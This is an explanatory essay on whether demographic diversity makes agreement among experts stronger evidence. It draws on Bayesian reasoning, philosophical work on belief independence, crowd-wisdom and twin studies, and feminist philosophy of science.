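# Demographic Diversity and the Independence of Expert Opinion

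## What agreement among experts can show

When several experts give the same answer to a question, people who cannot check the evidence themselves commonly treat the agreement as a reason to believe the answer. Philosophers in social epistemology, which studies how people depend on one another for knowledge, have discussed at length how strong a reason it is. Agreement among ten people is much stronger evidence if they reached the conclusion separately than if they all took it from the same source. Outsiders can seldom tell how experts reached their conclusions, but they can often see who the experts are, and may be tempted to put more trust in a panel that mixes men and women, nationalities and ages. Philosophers disagree about whether such a mix makes the agreement stronger evidence.

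In an invented case, a government ministry asks ten toxicologists whether an industrial solvent damages the liver, and all ten conclude that it does. Five are women and five are men, their ages range from 32 to 68, and they come from seven countries. The minister praises the panel's diversity and says that people so different could hardly all have made the same mistake. The toxicologists may well be right about the solvent, but the minister is treating their demographic differences as a reason to give their agreement more weight. Whether that is justified depends on why agreement is evidence at all.

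### Bayes' rule for agreeing experts

Suppose one toxicologist calls the solvent harmful. Her verdict is evidence of harm if she would be more likely to give it about a harmful solvent than about a harmless one. Statisticians call the ratio of those two probabilities the likelihood ratio. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a belief in the light of new evidence, is simplest when one works in odds, that is, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

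odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

A toxicologist who is right 70% of the time, whether or not a solvent is harmful, will call a harmful solvent harmful with probability 0.7 and a harmless one harmful with probability 0.3. If she calls a solvent harmful, the likelihood ratio is 0.7/0.3, or 7/3. Someone who began with even odds should then move to odds of 7 to 3, which is a probability of 70%.

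An expert's opinion is evidence only to the extent that it depends on whether the claim is true or false. A nervous toxicologist might raise the alarm over nine in ten harmful solvents, but also over eight in ten harmless ones. Her warning multiplies the odds that a solvent is harmful by only 9/8, which takes an undecided listener from 50% to about 53%. Her rare all-clear is much stronger evidence, since it halves those odds.

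Two colleagues, each also right 70% of the time, now agree with the first toxicologist. If the three judged independently, the listener multiplies the odds by 7/3 three times, which gives 343 to 27, or a probability of about 93%. If the colleagues just repeated what the first one told them, the listener multiplies only once, and the probability stays at 70%. The table also gives the figures for a listener who started at a probability of 10%.

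| Experts who agree | Odds multiplied by | Starting from 50% | Starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 2.3 | 70% | 21% |
| Two, independent | 5.4 | 84% | 38% |
| Three, independent | 12.7 | 93% | 59% |
| Ten, independent | about 4,800 | 99.98% | 99.8% |
| Ten, all repeating one source | 2.3 | 70% | 21% |

So the same ten signatures can make the minister's conclusion nearly certain or leave a doubter unconvinced. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Epistemology* describes a related result that the Marquis de Condorcet proved in 1785. If each member of a group is more than 50% likely to be right, and the members form their beliefs independently, a majority vote becomes more reliable as the group grows. Without independence, adding members may not make the vote any more reliable.

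People infer accuracy from agreement. Pfänder, De Courson and Mercier (2025), in *How wise is the crowd*, ran six experiments with 1,197 participants in the United Kingdom. Participants had no information about the informants' competence, but judged those who agreed with one another to be more accurate and more competent. They drew this inference less strongly when the informants had a systematic bias, as they should. But the paper also cites earlier work in which people overlooked many cases of informants sharing information, so a listener may reason properly from agreement and still count the same source several times.

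### Goldman's guru

In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) describes a guru whose slavish followers believe whatever he believes, and for no other reason. Goldman argues that a novice who already knows the guru's opinion should not become more confident on learning that a thousand followers share it. This is so even though every follower is exactly as reliable as the guru, since they all hold the same beliefs. Even a perfect record for each member of a group therefore doesn't show that one member's opinion adds evidence to another's.

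His proof uses the likelihood ratio. For two people, X and Y, who both affirm a claim, the probability calculus gives:

ratio for both together = ratio for X alone × (probability that Y agrees if X is right ÷ probability that Y agrees if X is wrong)

A blind follower agrees with the guru whether the guru is right or wrong, so the fraction in brackets is 1 divided by 1 and the second opinion changes nothing. The same is true of someone who agrees with the guru 80% of the time and is just as likely to do so when the guru is wrong as when he is right, because 0.8 divided by 0.8 is also 1. Goldman calls such a person a non-discriminating reflector. Y's agreement adds evidence only if Y is more likely to agree with X when X is right than when X is wrong.

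The formula also covers the cases in between, which are surely the commonest on real panels. Suppose the second toxicologist copies the first half the time and otherwise makes up her own mind, with her usual 70% accuracy. She agrees with a correct colleague 85% of the time and with a mistaken one 65% of the time, so her agreement multiplies the odds by about 1.3 and takes an undecided listener from 70% to 75%. An independent second opinion would have taken him to 84%. (One can express such losses as an effective number of experts, meaning the number of fully independent experts whose average would be as accurate as that of the actual group.)

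Goldman concludes that a novice cannot simply side with the larger camp. For example, ten toxicologists who all repeat one source might call a solvent harmful, while three independent ones call it harmless. If the source and the three independent toxicologists are each 70% accurate, and harm and no harm start out equally likely, the odds of harm become 7/3 divided by 343/27. The probability that the solvent is harmful is then about 16%.

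The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that a novice with no evidence to the contrary may treat experts' opinions as independent of one another, and so count heads. Goldman disagreed because it is extremely common for two people in one field to have been influenced by the same third person or group, even when neither has influenced the other. He did allow that scientists tend to criticise one another, which may give a novice good reason to presume some independence among them. This seems the right attitude to the ten toxicologists. They are not a guru's disciples, but we cannot rely on the 99.98% in the table until somebody finds out what they read and who taught them.

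### What independence is, and two things it is easily confused with

Two experts' opinions about a claim are evidentially independent if learning one does not help to predict the other once we know whether the claim is true. The philosopher Zach Barnett defines complete independence the same way in *Belief Dependence*, with separate conditions for true and false claims.

The clause about truth and falsity is there because good experts often agree simply by being right. Two independent toxicologists who are each right 70% of the time will give the same verdict on 58% of solvents (both right on 49%, both wrong on 9%). Knowing one verdict helps to predict the other, but only because it is evidence about the solvent. Dependence is whatever makes them agree more often than their accuracy alone would, and it does harm when they are both wrong.

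Experts who have never met or discussed a question may still not be independent, as Barnett's example of the chicken-sexers shows. Millions of people judge the sex of a chicken by its strut, a method that is right 90% of the time and that, by stipulation, nobody ever misapplies. They may have discovered the method separately and never spoken to one another. If they all call a passing chicken male, a bystander should be 90% confident that it is male, just as if only one of them had spoken. If a single person using a different method, based on head movements and also 90% reliable, then calls the bird female, the bystander should consider the two sexes equally likely.

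Real methods can be misapplied, so colleagues who share a method seldom hold exactly the same opinion. But if all ten toxicologists, in their seven countries, ran the same standard analysis on the same rat study, a flaw in that study would mislead all of them, even though they have never met. A common teacher can have a similar effect. Barnett imagines students who never copy, but whose teacher explains some topics clearly and others confusingly, so they tend to get the same problems right and the same ones wrong.

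Contact between experts need not destroy their independence. Goldman describes an expert who listens to a colleague's reasons, thinks of objections that the colleague never considered, finds answers to them, and only then concurs. Barnett describes a student who copies a classmate's answer but checks it, with an even chance of catching a mistake. A toxicologist with no data of her own could check a colleague's report in the same way, endorsing it whenever it is right and finding the error in half the cases in which it is wrong. Her agreement would double the odds that the report is right and raise a listener's confidence in it from 70% to about 82%, nearly as much as an independent expert's agreement would. If she reads just as carefully but always ends up endorsing the report, her agreement gives the listener no further evidence.

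Contact between people does harm when they give weight to one another's conclusions without seeing the reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the information cascade, which Bikhchandani and colleagues first identified in 1992. In one example, almost everyone in a group has private information that one company's stock is better than another's. The first buyer has information pointing the other way and buys the worse stock. The second sees the purchase, reasonably gives it some weight, and buys the same stock. The third sees two purchases and has even more reason to follow. The error spreads although each buyer behaves sensibly, and the private information that would have corrected it is never revealed. A panel whose members announce their verdicts in turn runs the same risk.

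People also confuse independence with thinking for oneself. Barnett discusses the philosopher Jennifer Lackey's distinction between parroting a source and relying on it autonomously, which involves assessing its reliability and watching for reasons to doubt it. Lackey holds that an autonomous believer's agreement can add support even when the belief depends on somebody else's. Barnett accepts much of this: if a listener does not yet know whether the copying student trusts his classmate, learning that he copied her is some evidence that she is trustworthy. However, the support comes from his favourable opinion of her, so once the listener knows that opinion, the copied answer adds nothing. The chicken-sexers are also rational and have good evidence for their method, but they still count as one opinion. Much the same is true of ten conscientious toxicologists who have each thought hard about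 the same misleading dataset.

Barnett adds that whether experts' opinions are independent depends on what the person judging them knows before hearing the verdicts, so a new fact about how the experts work can change how much weight the judge should give their agreement. Barnett also treats independence as a property of opinions rather than of experts, who may be independent on one question but not on another. For example, two toxicologists may have run separate experiments on the liver but taken their views about the kidney from the same handbook.

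### Demographic, cognitive and social diversity

In *The Epistemic Significance of Diversity*, Rolin (2019) distinguishes cognitive diversity from social diversity. A group is cognitively diverse when its members have, for instance, different research styles and skills, different perspectives on the subject, or access to different bodies of evidence. It is socially diverse when they differ in moral and political values, or in social locations such as gender, ethnic identity, nationality and race.

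Demographic diversity covers differences in gender, ethnicity, age, nationality and similar categories, and it is what the minister had in mind. It helps to have this term as well as the wider one, social diversity, because a person's nationality is far easier to see than his politics. The philosopher Boaz Miller, who makes social diversity one of his conditions for trusting a consensus, uses the term widely enough to include employers, funding ties and habits.

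A group can have one kind of diversity and lack another. The ten toxicologists come from different countries, but they may have trained in the same laboratory and relied on the same rat study. Four Danish men, all about sixty, might instead study the solvent in four different ways. One follows the health records of factory workers, one exposes rats to the solvent, one studies what it does to liver cells in a dish, and one measures how much of it workers breathe in. These men are demographically similar, but contaminated feed in the rat laboratory would not affect the factory records.

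Real panels that assess chemical hazards divide the work in roughly this way. IARC's *Report of the Advisory Group to Recommend an Update to the Preamble* (2019) concerns the monographs in which the International Agency for Research on Cancer classifies substances and other agents by the strength of the evidence that they cause cancer. It lists three streams of evidence: studies of cancer in humans, experiments on animals, and data on the mechanisms by which an agent might act. A separate subgroup reviews each stream, and a fourth deals with human exposure. IARC's report of the same title for its Handbooks describes how the agency chose the advisers for that series. It selected them for expertise in fields such as epidemiology, toxicology and screening, and separately considered gender balance and demographic diversity.

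Cognitive diversity does not guarantee independence either. The Dane with the factory records may depend on his colleague's exposure measurements, so one faulty instrument could mislead them both. But when experts' strengths complement one another, their agreement can be worth more than that of independent experts. Barnett works out an extreme case in which two people are each right five times in six but are never wrong on the same question. They agree on two thirds of questions, and whenever they agree they are right. Barnett grants that so perfect a fit is unrealistic, but he thinks milder versions almost certainly occur.

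How much demographic diversity reveals about the independence of experts' opinions remains in dispute. One view is that it reveals little. Gender and nationality are poor proxies for independence, because two toxicologists from different continents may have learnt from the same textbook and downloaded the same data. On this view, if the methods and data are open to inspection, it is better to inspect them than to consider the experts' demographics. Other philosophers hold that social position shapes what experts take for granted. Rolin explains Helen Longino's argument that data support a hypothesis only with the help of background assumptions, which are often unstated beliefs connecting the data to the hypothesis. Values can enter through these assumptions without the scientist noticing, and people more easily notice values that differ from their own. Experts of similar background might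 thus share an error that no list of their datasets would reveal. Goldman himself mentions the concern of feminist epistemologists that a discipline which excludes certain viewpoints may fail to gather relevant evidence or to see its significance. Longino and Alison Wylie, who also defends the value of social diversity, both concede that it does not automatically bring cognitive diversity. This narrows the disagreement, which will often depend on whether the answer to the panel's particular question rests on an assumption that people in different social positions would be likely to make differently.

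## Test whether demographic groups judge the question differently

The minister's argument depends on whether men and women tend to answer this kind of question differently. If they don't, and each expert forms their own judgment, a mix of men and women doesn't make their agreement stronger evidence. Any independence among the ten toxicologists, five women and five men, must then come from something else, such as their data or training. Researchers have often asked many people the same question and compared the answers by group, so an outsider can look up the difference between the groups' average answers, or demographic gap.

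### Crowds of eight

If several people estimate a number separately, the average of their estimates is usually closer to the truth than a typical single estimate, because some guess too high and others too low. Psychologists call this the wisdom of crowds. In *Demographically diverse crowds are typically not much wiser than homogeneous crowds*, De Oliveira and Nisbett (2018) used simulations and seven survey studies to test whether socially mixed crowds are more accurate than uniform ones.

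The University of Michigan's press release *Diversity only marginally boosts accuracy of group's predictions* (2018) describes nine judgment tasks. Among other things, participants predicted the points in a football game between rivals and the votes for presidential candidates, and judged opinions on political statements and ratings of two dozen books. The psychologists built crowds by averaging the estimates of eight randomly chosen participants. According to *The value of maintaining diversity when selecting experts* (Baars, 2021), a bachelor's thesis that builds on the study, a mixed crowd had four people from each of two categories, such as men and women, while a uniform crowd had eight from one category. The psychologists varied one characteristic at a time, so they did not test panels that differ in gender, age and nationality at once.

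Mixed crowds were sometimes more accurate, but typically by a very small margin. This seems to be because estimates varied more within the groups than between them, as Baars reports. The lead author said in the press release that "not all women think alike, not all liberals think alike". In Baars's own survey of 162 participants, choosing people who differed in one demographic characteristic did not significantly lower the correlation between their estimates, though a student survey of that size is weak evidence.

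### Three conditions for a gain

De Oliveira and Nisbett identify three conditions that must all hold for a small mixed crowd to beat a uniform one. Social identity must predict people's judgments, its effect must be at least moderate in size, and the groups' average estimates must "bracket" the truth, with one above it and the other below. Their surveys suggest that real judgment tasks rarely meet these conditions.

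The bracketing condition is the easiest to overlook. Suppose that a solvent has made 100 workers ill, and that experts must estimate the number without knowing it. If women's estimates average 90 and men's average 115, an equal mix of the two averages 102.5. The mixed panel is off by 2.5, while the women alone are off by 10 and the men alone by 15. Now suppose instead that the women average 110 and the men 120. The mix averages 115, which is better than the men alone but worse than the women alone. The mixed panel's error of 15 is exactly what one would expect from choosing one of the two groups by tossing a coin. (A scorer who squares the errors, and so punishes large ones more heavily, would give the mix slight credit: 225 against an average of 250 for the two groups.)

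Bracketing also doesn't guarantee that the mix will beat the better group. If the women average 99 and the men 120, their averages lie on either side of the truth, but the mix averages 109.5, which is much further off than the women's average. An equal mix beats both groups only when the larger group error is less than three times the smaller.

The size of the gap between groups matters because individuals also vary around their group's average. Barneron, Yaniv and colleagues (2024), in *Genetically-diverse crowds are wiser*, model an estimate as the sum of the truth, a systematic bias and a random error. Averaging eight people's estimates removes most of the random error, whoever the eight people are. Mixing groups can remove only the part of the bias that differs between them, so it helps little when the gap is small.

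One can calculate how little. Statisticians measure scatter by the standard deviation, which is roughly the distance of a typical estimate from the average. Call it s, and suppose it is the same in both groups. Suppose also, as generously as possible to mixing, that the two averages lie at equal distances above and below the truth, with a gap of g between them. A uniform crowd of eight is then biased by g/2, and a mixed crowd has no bias at all:

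expected squared error, uniform crowd = (g/2)² + s²/8

expected squared error, mixed crowd = s²/8

The last column of the table compares the square roots of these two quantities. The middle column shows how far the groups overlap, assuming estimates follow a bell-shaped normal distribution. If a gap made no difference, this figure would be 50%.

| Gap between group averages | Chance that a random member of the higher group gives the higher estimate | Error removed by mixing a crowd of eight |
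|---|---|---|
| 0.1 standard deviations | 53% | 1% |
| 0.2 standard deviations | 56% | 4% |
| 0.5 standard deviations | 64% | 18% |
| 0.8 standard deviations | 71% | 34% |

Psychologists commonly call a gap of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. In a panel of about eight, mixing groups with a small gap barely reduces the error, even when the groups' errors cancel perfectly. In large crowds the random errors average out, so bias makes up more of the error that remains. With a hundred people, mixing groups with a gap of 0.2 would remove 29% of the error. A survey of hundreds of experts therefore has more to gain from demographic balance than a committee does, provided that the groups err in opposite directions.

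### What twins can and cannot show

If people of similar background make similar mistakes, a pair of twins should make a poor panel. Barneron and colleagues tested this with 602 young Israelis from a long-running study of twins. Participants averaged nearly 12 years old in the first study and 16 and a half in the second. Each twin worked alone at a computer, estimating the number of candies in nine photographed jars that held between 120 and 607 each. The psychologists then averaged the estimates in pairs, matching each twin either with their own co-twin or with someone else's.

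In both studies, unrelated pairs were more accurate than pairs of identical twins, by about a tenth of a standard deviation. The unrelated pairs' estimates also lay further apart, correlated less with each other and fell on opposite sides of the truth more often.

The results for fraternal twins are evidence against the idea that a shared upbringing produces shared errors. Fraternal twins also grow up together, and twin researchers ordinarily assume that a shared home makes same-sex fraternal twins as alike as it makes identical ones. Yet fraternal co-twins did no worse than unrelated pairs, whether or not the two were of the same sex. Barneron and colleagues therefore attribute the effect to genes, of which identical twins share virtually all and fraternal twins on average half. That conclusion needs some caution, because the contrast between identical and same-sex fraternal twins was clear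 in the second study but small enough in the first to be due to chance.

The fraternal twins are more instructive for anyone judging a panel. They shared an age, sex, nationality and family, yet were as good a pair as two people from different families. Perhaps counting candies depends very little on what people learn from their families. A common upbringing could matter more on questions where people rely on learnt assumptions, but this experiment gives no evidence of that.

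### Gaps among experts

De Oliveira and Nisbett's participants were mostly not experts in what they were judging. Colleen Seifert, commenting on an account of the study in the University of Michigan's newspaper, The University Record, noted that the tasks called for estimates without much knowledge. Expertise should narrow any gap between men and women, because those who train in the same field learn the same methods. But people often ask experts questions on which the data leave much to judgment, and a gap might reappear there.

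Judges' votes are useful for this test because they are on the record and cover many kinds of case. In *Untangling the Causal Effects of Sex on Judging*, Boyd, Epstein and Martin (2010) compared the votes of men and women on the United States federal courts of appeals in 13 areas of law. They matched votes that judges had cast in otherwise similar circumstances and found a consistent difference only in sex discrimination cases, where male judges were about 10 percentage points less likely to side with the person alleging discrimination. If ten judges heard such a case, replacing five of the men with women would be expected to add half a vote for that person.

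Economists show a similar pattern. May, McGarvey and Whaples (2014), in *Are Disagreements among Male and Female Economists Marginal at Best?*, surveyed members of the American Economic Association. They controlled for type of employer and decade of doctorate, since women are more numerous among younger economists and an apparent gender gap might really be an age gap. Men and women agreed in many areas but differed on the minimum wage, labour standards, health insurance, the explanation of the gender wage gap, and equality of opportunity in the labour market and in economics itself.

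Male and female toxicologists also judge risk differently, at least on broad questions. Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues (1997) surveyed the British Toxicology Society for *Evaluating chemical risks* and found that women were far more likely than men to rate risks to society as high. Because all the respondents were toxicologists, women knowing less about the science cannot explain the gap, though some people had explained similar gaps among the general public that way.

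In all three professions, the gaps appear on questions about how serious a danger is, what a government should do, or how women are treated. An expert's values or experience could easily affect the answers. The minister asked a narrower question, whether a solvent damages the liver. The survey of toxicologists did not cover that kind of question, and a gap in general attitudes to risk may not carry over to the reading of a particular rat study. The mix of men and women on the panel would have been much more relevant if the minister had asked whether to ban the solvent.

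If the groups do judge the question differently, the same verdict can be stronger evidence from one group than from the other. Suppose that female toxicologists call 80% of harmful solvents harmful, but also 40% of harmless ones, while the figures for male toxicologists are 60% and 20%. If half of all solvents are harmful, both groups are right 70% of the time. A woman's warning multiplies the odds of harm by 0.8/0.4, or 2, and a man's by 0.6/0.2, or 3. The pairs compare as follows for an undecided listener if the verdicts are otherwise independent.

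| Two experts who agree | Probability of harm if both say "harmful" | Probability of no harm if both say "harmless" |
|---|---|---|
| Two women | 80% | 90% |
| One woman and one man | 86% | 86% |
| Two men | 90% | 80% |

Agreement between a man and a woman is never the strongest evidence. Men in this example are slower than women to warn of harm, so two men who warn are more convincing than a mixed pair, and two women who see no harm are the most reassuring. A mixed pair gives the same moderately strong evidence whichever way it agrees, which is useful if one must choose the panel before knowing its verdict. In general, agreement counts for more when it goes against the known leaning of the people who agree. An expert's own record is a far better guide to that leaning than his or her sex, and a judge who has the record should use it.

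### Analysts who share the same data

Opinion surveys don't show why men and women in a profession disagree, since the two groups may read different studies. A cleaner test is to give many researchers the same data and see whether their characteristics predict their findings.

Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018), in *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, asked 29 teams whether football referees give more red cards to players with dark skin. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine did not. Their estimates of the odds of a red card for dark-skinned players ranged from 0.89 to 2.93 times the odds for light-skinned players. Neither the analysts' earlier beliefs nor their level of expertise readily explained the spread.

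In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis reveals a hidden universe of uncertainty* (2022), Breznau, Rinke and colleagues gave 73 teams the same data on whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. The teams' estimates ranged from large negative effects to large positive ones. The organisers recorded each team's analytical choices and the researchers' expertise and expectations, but these factors left more than 95% of the variation in the numerical results unexplained.

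These projects mostly tested beliefs and expertise, so they tell us only indirectly about gender or nationality. But beliefs and expertise bear more closely on the analysis than demographics do, and they predicted little about a team's result, so its demographic make-up probably wouldn't predict much either. However, *Ideological Bias in Estimates of the Impact of Immigration* (Borjas and Breznau 2024) reanalysed the immigration experiment and found that teams in favour of immigration estimated more positive effects on support for social programmes than teams opposed to it. Political attitude is a form of social diversity in the wide sense, and it may affect results through the background assumptions that researchers bring to their models, but nobody can infer it from a list of names and nationalities.

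Differences in how people think can also make a crowd more accurate. In three experiments, *Enhancing the Wisdom of the Crowd With Cognitive-Process Diversity* compared crowds that combined intuitive and analytical judgments with crowds that used only one of the two. The combined crowds were more accurate. Their advantage generally held for both small and large crowds, and it grew with crowd size before levelling off. In one experiment, they beat the purely analytical crowds even though the intuitive judgments were individually less accurate, because errors correlated less between intuitive and analytical judges than within either group.

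### Panels whose members talk to one another

Seifert also objected that the members of the crowds in these studies never met. Another commenter, David Bleckley, pointed to Scott Page, who studies more complicated tasks and finds that diversity helps. Baars summarises one such experiment by Hong and Page, in which a randomly selected group of competent problem-solvers outperformed a group of the best individual performers. However, Hong and Page were concerned with differences in how people solve problems, and people of different nationalities may not differ in that way.

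There is some evidence that a demographic mix changes how people treat one another's opinions. In *Hidden figures*, Peters (2021) describes an experiment by Levine and colleagues in which people traded assets online in ethnically uniform or ethnically mixed markets. The traders knew the make-up of their market but not who had made which bid. Prices in mixed markets fitted the assets' true values 58% better. In uniform markets, even skilled traders bought and sold above true value, and people more readily accepted speculative prices. Traders in mixed markets were probably less willing to assume that other people's prices were right. If so, the mix would have protected independence by discouraging the kind of following seen in an information cascade, and it could have done this even if all the ethnic groups valued assets in the same way.

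Baars also cites research by Phillips and Loyd, who found that members of groups with visible differences voiced more opinions and engaged more with the task. But members of a mixed group can also influence one another's judgments. Boyd, Epstein and Martin found that male judges sitting with a woman were more likely to rule for the person alleging sex discrimination. The women may have given the men new information or arguments, which would improve the decision. It would also mean that the votes were not independent, so an outsider who counted a man's and a woman's agreement as two separate opinions would overestimate the support for the ruling.

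Wallrich, Opara and colleagues (2024), in *The Relationship Between Team Diversity and Team Performance*, combined 2,638 results from 615 reports. They published their analysis plan in advance, which limited their freedom to choose a convenient method afterwards. Demographic, job-related and cognitive diversity were all associated with better performance on average, but each correlation was below 0.1, which means it accounts for less than 1% of the variation in team performance. The link was somewhat stronger for complex and creative tasks.

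This result gives little support to the claim that demographically mixed teams perform much better, but cognitive diversity, which should be the more useful kind, hardly did better. This may be partly because teams need to cooperate as well as judge, and people who think differently may find it harder to agree on a plan. Team performance is also a poor measure of what the minister wants to know, because a slow and quarrelsome research team may still produce two separate lines of evidence.

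### How to read a demographic gap

To apply this to a panel, a listener should find a survey in which the same kind of expert answered the same kind of question, and compare the gap between groups with the spread within them. If the gap is under about half a standard deviation and the panel has about ten members, the demographic mix makes their agreement only slightly stronger evidence. If the gap is larger, it matters that both groups are on the panel, and a verdict against a group's usual leaning counts for more than one in line with it. If no such survey exists, the demographic mix should not change the listener's estimate of how independent the experts are.

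The most common mistake is probably to assume, without checking, that groups judge a question differently. In *Overestimating the wisdom of socially diverse crowds* (2016), de Oliveira Chen and Nisbett asked people to guess how different groups had answered questions from their earlier surveys. For example, participants guessed what conservatives and liberals had predicted for Ted Cruz in the Ohio primary, and what Ohio State and Michigan fans had predicted for a football game between their teams. They overestimated how much identity had affected the answers. Asked whether mixed or uniform crowds would be more accurate, 58% chose the mixed crowd for politics, 56% for football and 84% for a question about attendance at a festival concert. Only 10% to 18% gave the correct answer, that the two would do about equally well.

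The psychologists then simulated crowds as if the imagined answers were real. For politics and football, mixed crowds were still no more accurate than uniform ones, because the imagined groups did not err far enough in opposite directions. Mixing reduced the error only for the concert, by about a quarter. So people who expected a benefit in politics or football were wrong about how much the groups differed, and mixing would not have helped even if they had been right.

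Another mistake is to assume that a gap on one question holds for others. The judges differed on sex discrimination but not on the other 12 areas. A survey that reports only the overall average can also miss gaps on individual questions. If women's estimates are too high on one solvent and too low on the next, the average gap may be zero even though the women shared an error on each.

People may also assume that the two groups err in opposite directions and that the truth lies midway between them. If the groups average 110 and 120 and the truth is 100, the midpoint is further off than the first group's average. Nobody yet knows the answer to most questions that reach an expert panel, so nobody can check whether it lies between the groups' averages. A gap on its own also doesn't show which group is mistaken. If female toxicologists rate chemical risks higher than their male colleagues do,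 the women may be too worried, the men may be too relaxed, or both may be wrong in the same direction.

Finally, the absence of a gap doesn't show that the experts depend on one another. Men and women might give the same range of answers about the solvent because both groups include people who work with factory records, rats and liver cells, or because all of them read the same rat study. A comparison by sex can't distinguish these cases, so one has to ask what each expert read.

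## Ask what social position could add to the question

Experts who share an unstated background assumption may never notice it, and a survey might not reveal it either, because surveys only compare answers to questions someone thought to ask. Philosophers who defend the value of social diversity start from this problem. They can accept that an expert's gender or nationality reveals little about which datasets she has used, and still hold that a socially mixed panel is more likely to notice its own assumptions.

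### How values can enter the evidence

Longino (1992) sets out an influential version of the argument in *Taking Gender Seriously in Philosophy of Science*. She holds that observation and experiment are the best support a scientific claim can have, but bear on a hypothesis only through such assumptions. Suppose rats exposed to the ministry's solvent develop liver damage. Toxicologists who treat this as evidence about people assume that a human liver handles the solvent much as a rat's does. If the laboratory used only male rats, they also assume that females would react the same way.

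Okruhlik (1994), in *Gender and the Biological Sciences*, describes that last assumption as a habit of biomedical research. Experimenters treated male rats as the standard and female hormones as a nuisance that obscured the results. All ten toxicologists could make this assumption without writing it down.

Such assumptions can carry values. On Longino's account, as Rolin explains it, an assumption does so when it leads scientists to emphasise some socially important aspects of a subject over others, or when it has socially important consequences. Taking the male body as the standard may do both, if women later work with chemicals that researchers tested only on males. The scientists need not have wished to favour men, so someone who cares only about the truth can rely on a value-laden assumption as easily as someone chasing a prize.

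Scientists usually deal with one another's biases through criticism. If one toxicologist plays down the solvent's dangers because she dislikes regulation, colleagues who don't share her politics will probably object. If everyone on the panel shares her outlook, nobody objects, because nobody recognizes that a value is influencing the judgment. Longino points out that criticism therefore suppresses values peculiar to individuals, while those shared by the whole group go unnoticed.

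Longino concludes that a scientific community is reliable to the extent that it meets four conditions. Its members must have ways of spreading criticism, respond to that criticism, have public standards for judging theories, and treat one another as intellectual equals. Gender, race and class bear on the last condition. If nearly all members are of one sex, race or class, Longino takes this as evidence, unless someone explains it away, that the community has failed to treat all qualified people as equals. It may then lack critics who would have noticed its shared assumptions.

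Okruhlik argues that the origin of hypotheses matters even though testing can weed out bad ones, because scientists can only compare a hypothesis with rivals that somebody has proposed. If all the hypotheses rest on the same mistaken assumption, even perfect testing will only pick the best of them, and the assumption will survive. Further tests may then make the chosen hypothesis look increasingly well confirmed.

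### Man the hunter and woman the gatherer

Longino and Okruhlik both illustrate the argument with a dispute about human evolution. Anthropologists wanted to explain how our ancestors came to use tools and became so intelligent. Their evidence was fossils, stone tools and reports on people who still lived by hunting and gathering. Darwin had suggested in *The Descent of Man* (1871) that men sharpened their reason and powers of invention by hunting, making weapons and defending their families, and ended up superior to women. Later anthropologists who thought male hunting drove human evolution explained tool use as a result of it.

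In 1983 Longino and Ruth Doell compared this account with a newer one, which critics of the hunting story had developed from much the same evidence. According to their summary, which Okruhlik quotes, women needed more food during pregnancy and then had to feed their young, first with milk and later with what they gathered on the savanna. On this view they had good reason to invent tools, probably starting with sticks and reeds. Such materials seldom survive, so tool use might have begun long before the oldest stone tools.

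| | Man the hunter | Woman the gatherer |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed driving force | Men's hunting | Women's need to feed themselves and their young |
| Tools that matter most | Stone | Sticks, reeds and other organic materials, much earlier |
| What the tools were for | Hunting | Digging, carrying, preparing food, defence against predators |
| Main innovators | Men | Women |

The evidence alone didn't settle the matter, and both accounts assume that one sex's behaviour was central to the evolution of the whole species. Okruhlik thinks the second account is important because it revealed how much the first had depended on an assumption. She doesn't claim that the second is true.

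Researchers could at least test some of what each side took for granted, such as how much food came from gathering. Richard Lee found that among the !Kung, a foraging people of southern Africa, the plants that women gathered made up 60% to 80% of the diet by weight. (Meat contains more energy than most plants, so the share by weight may exaggerate the share of calories, but Lee's comparison of many foraging societies found that gathering usually provided more of those too.)

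The way this finding emerged doesn't fit the simplest version of Longino's argument. Lee is a man, and he presented his data in 1966 at a conference in Chicago called "Man the Hunter", where most of the participants were men. *The Meanings and Dividends of Man the Hunter* (Venkataraman, Hagen and colleagues, 2026) shows that the participants held very different views. One called hunting the "master behavior pattern of the human species", while another pointed out that women hunt in many societies. Several thought the conference's title was sexist.

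Women who entered anthropology in the 1960s and 1970s gave such evidence more weight. According to *The myth of man the hunter*, an essay from the Institute of Art and Ideas, female graduate students wanted to know what the women were doing while the men hunted, and argued that gathering was what sustained communities. In 1975 the anthropologist Sally Slocum condemned the hunting account as "a theory that leaves out half the human species". But these critics often published in new feminist journals such as *Signs* rather than the leading anthropological ones, which limited their influence. In Longino's terms, the field had gained critics but was slow to respond to them.

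Okruhlik thinks it's no coincidence that hypotheses like this one appeared as women gained political power and university posts. The timing is suggestive, but new data on foragers were also arriving, and men could take up feminist ideas too. We can't tell how soon an all-male profession would have come up with the rival account.

Neither story has held up completely. Venkataraman and colleagues describe a broad consensus that humans evolved to rely heavily on both plants and animals, and that this required extensive cooperation within and between the sexes. Researchers still disagree about when men and women began to divide the work. Proposed dates range from the Pliocene, more than two and a half million years ago, to the last 12,000 years. So the rival hypothesis seems to have helped mainly by giving anthropologists more to test.

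### What primatologists thought worth watching

Primate research offers a similar case. According to Scientific American's *Point of View Affects How Science Is Done*, men did almost all the early research on primate behaviour, and they generally followed Darwin in concentrating on how males compete for females. The idea that females might play an active part, and might mate with many males, received little attention until women began observing primates in the field. To explain this, the anthropologist Sarah Hrdy suggested that if a female lemur dominated a male, or a female langur left her group to approach strange males, a woman in the field "might be more likely to follow, watch, and wonder" than to dismiss it as a fluke.

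This explanation requires only that women and men find different events worth watching, not that they reason differently. But it is one anthropologist's interpretation, and nobody seems to have tested it by having men and women observe the same troop.

Nationality made a difference too. In the 1930s and 1940s, American primatologists tried to intrude as little as possible and rarely followed individual animals for many years. Japanese researchers paid more attention to status and relationships and ran longer studies. They discovered that females had their own rank order and that lineages of related females formed the stable core of the group. Scientific American traces this to the greater weight Japanese society gives to relationships. Someone judging the researchers would still have learnt more from their methods than from their nationality, for example by asking how long each team had watched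 the same animals. But before the Japanese results came out, an outsider might not have known to ask this.

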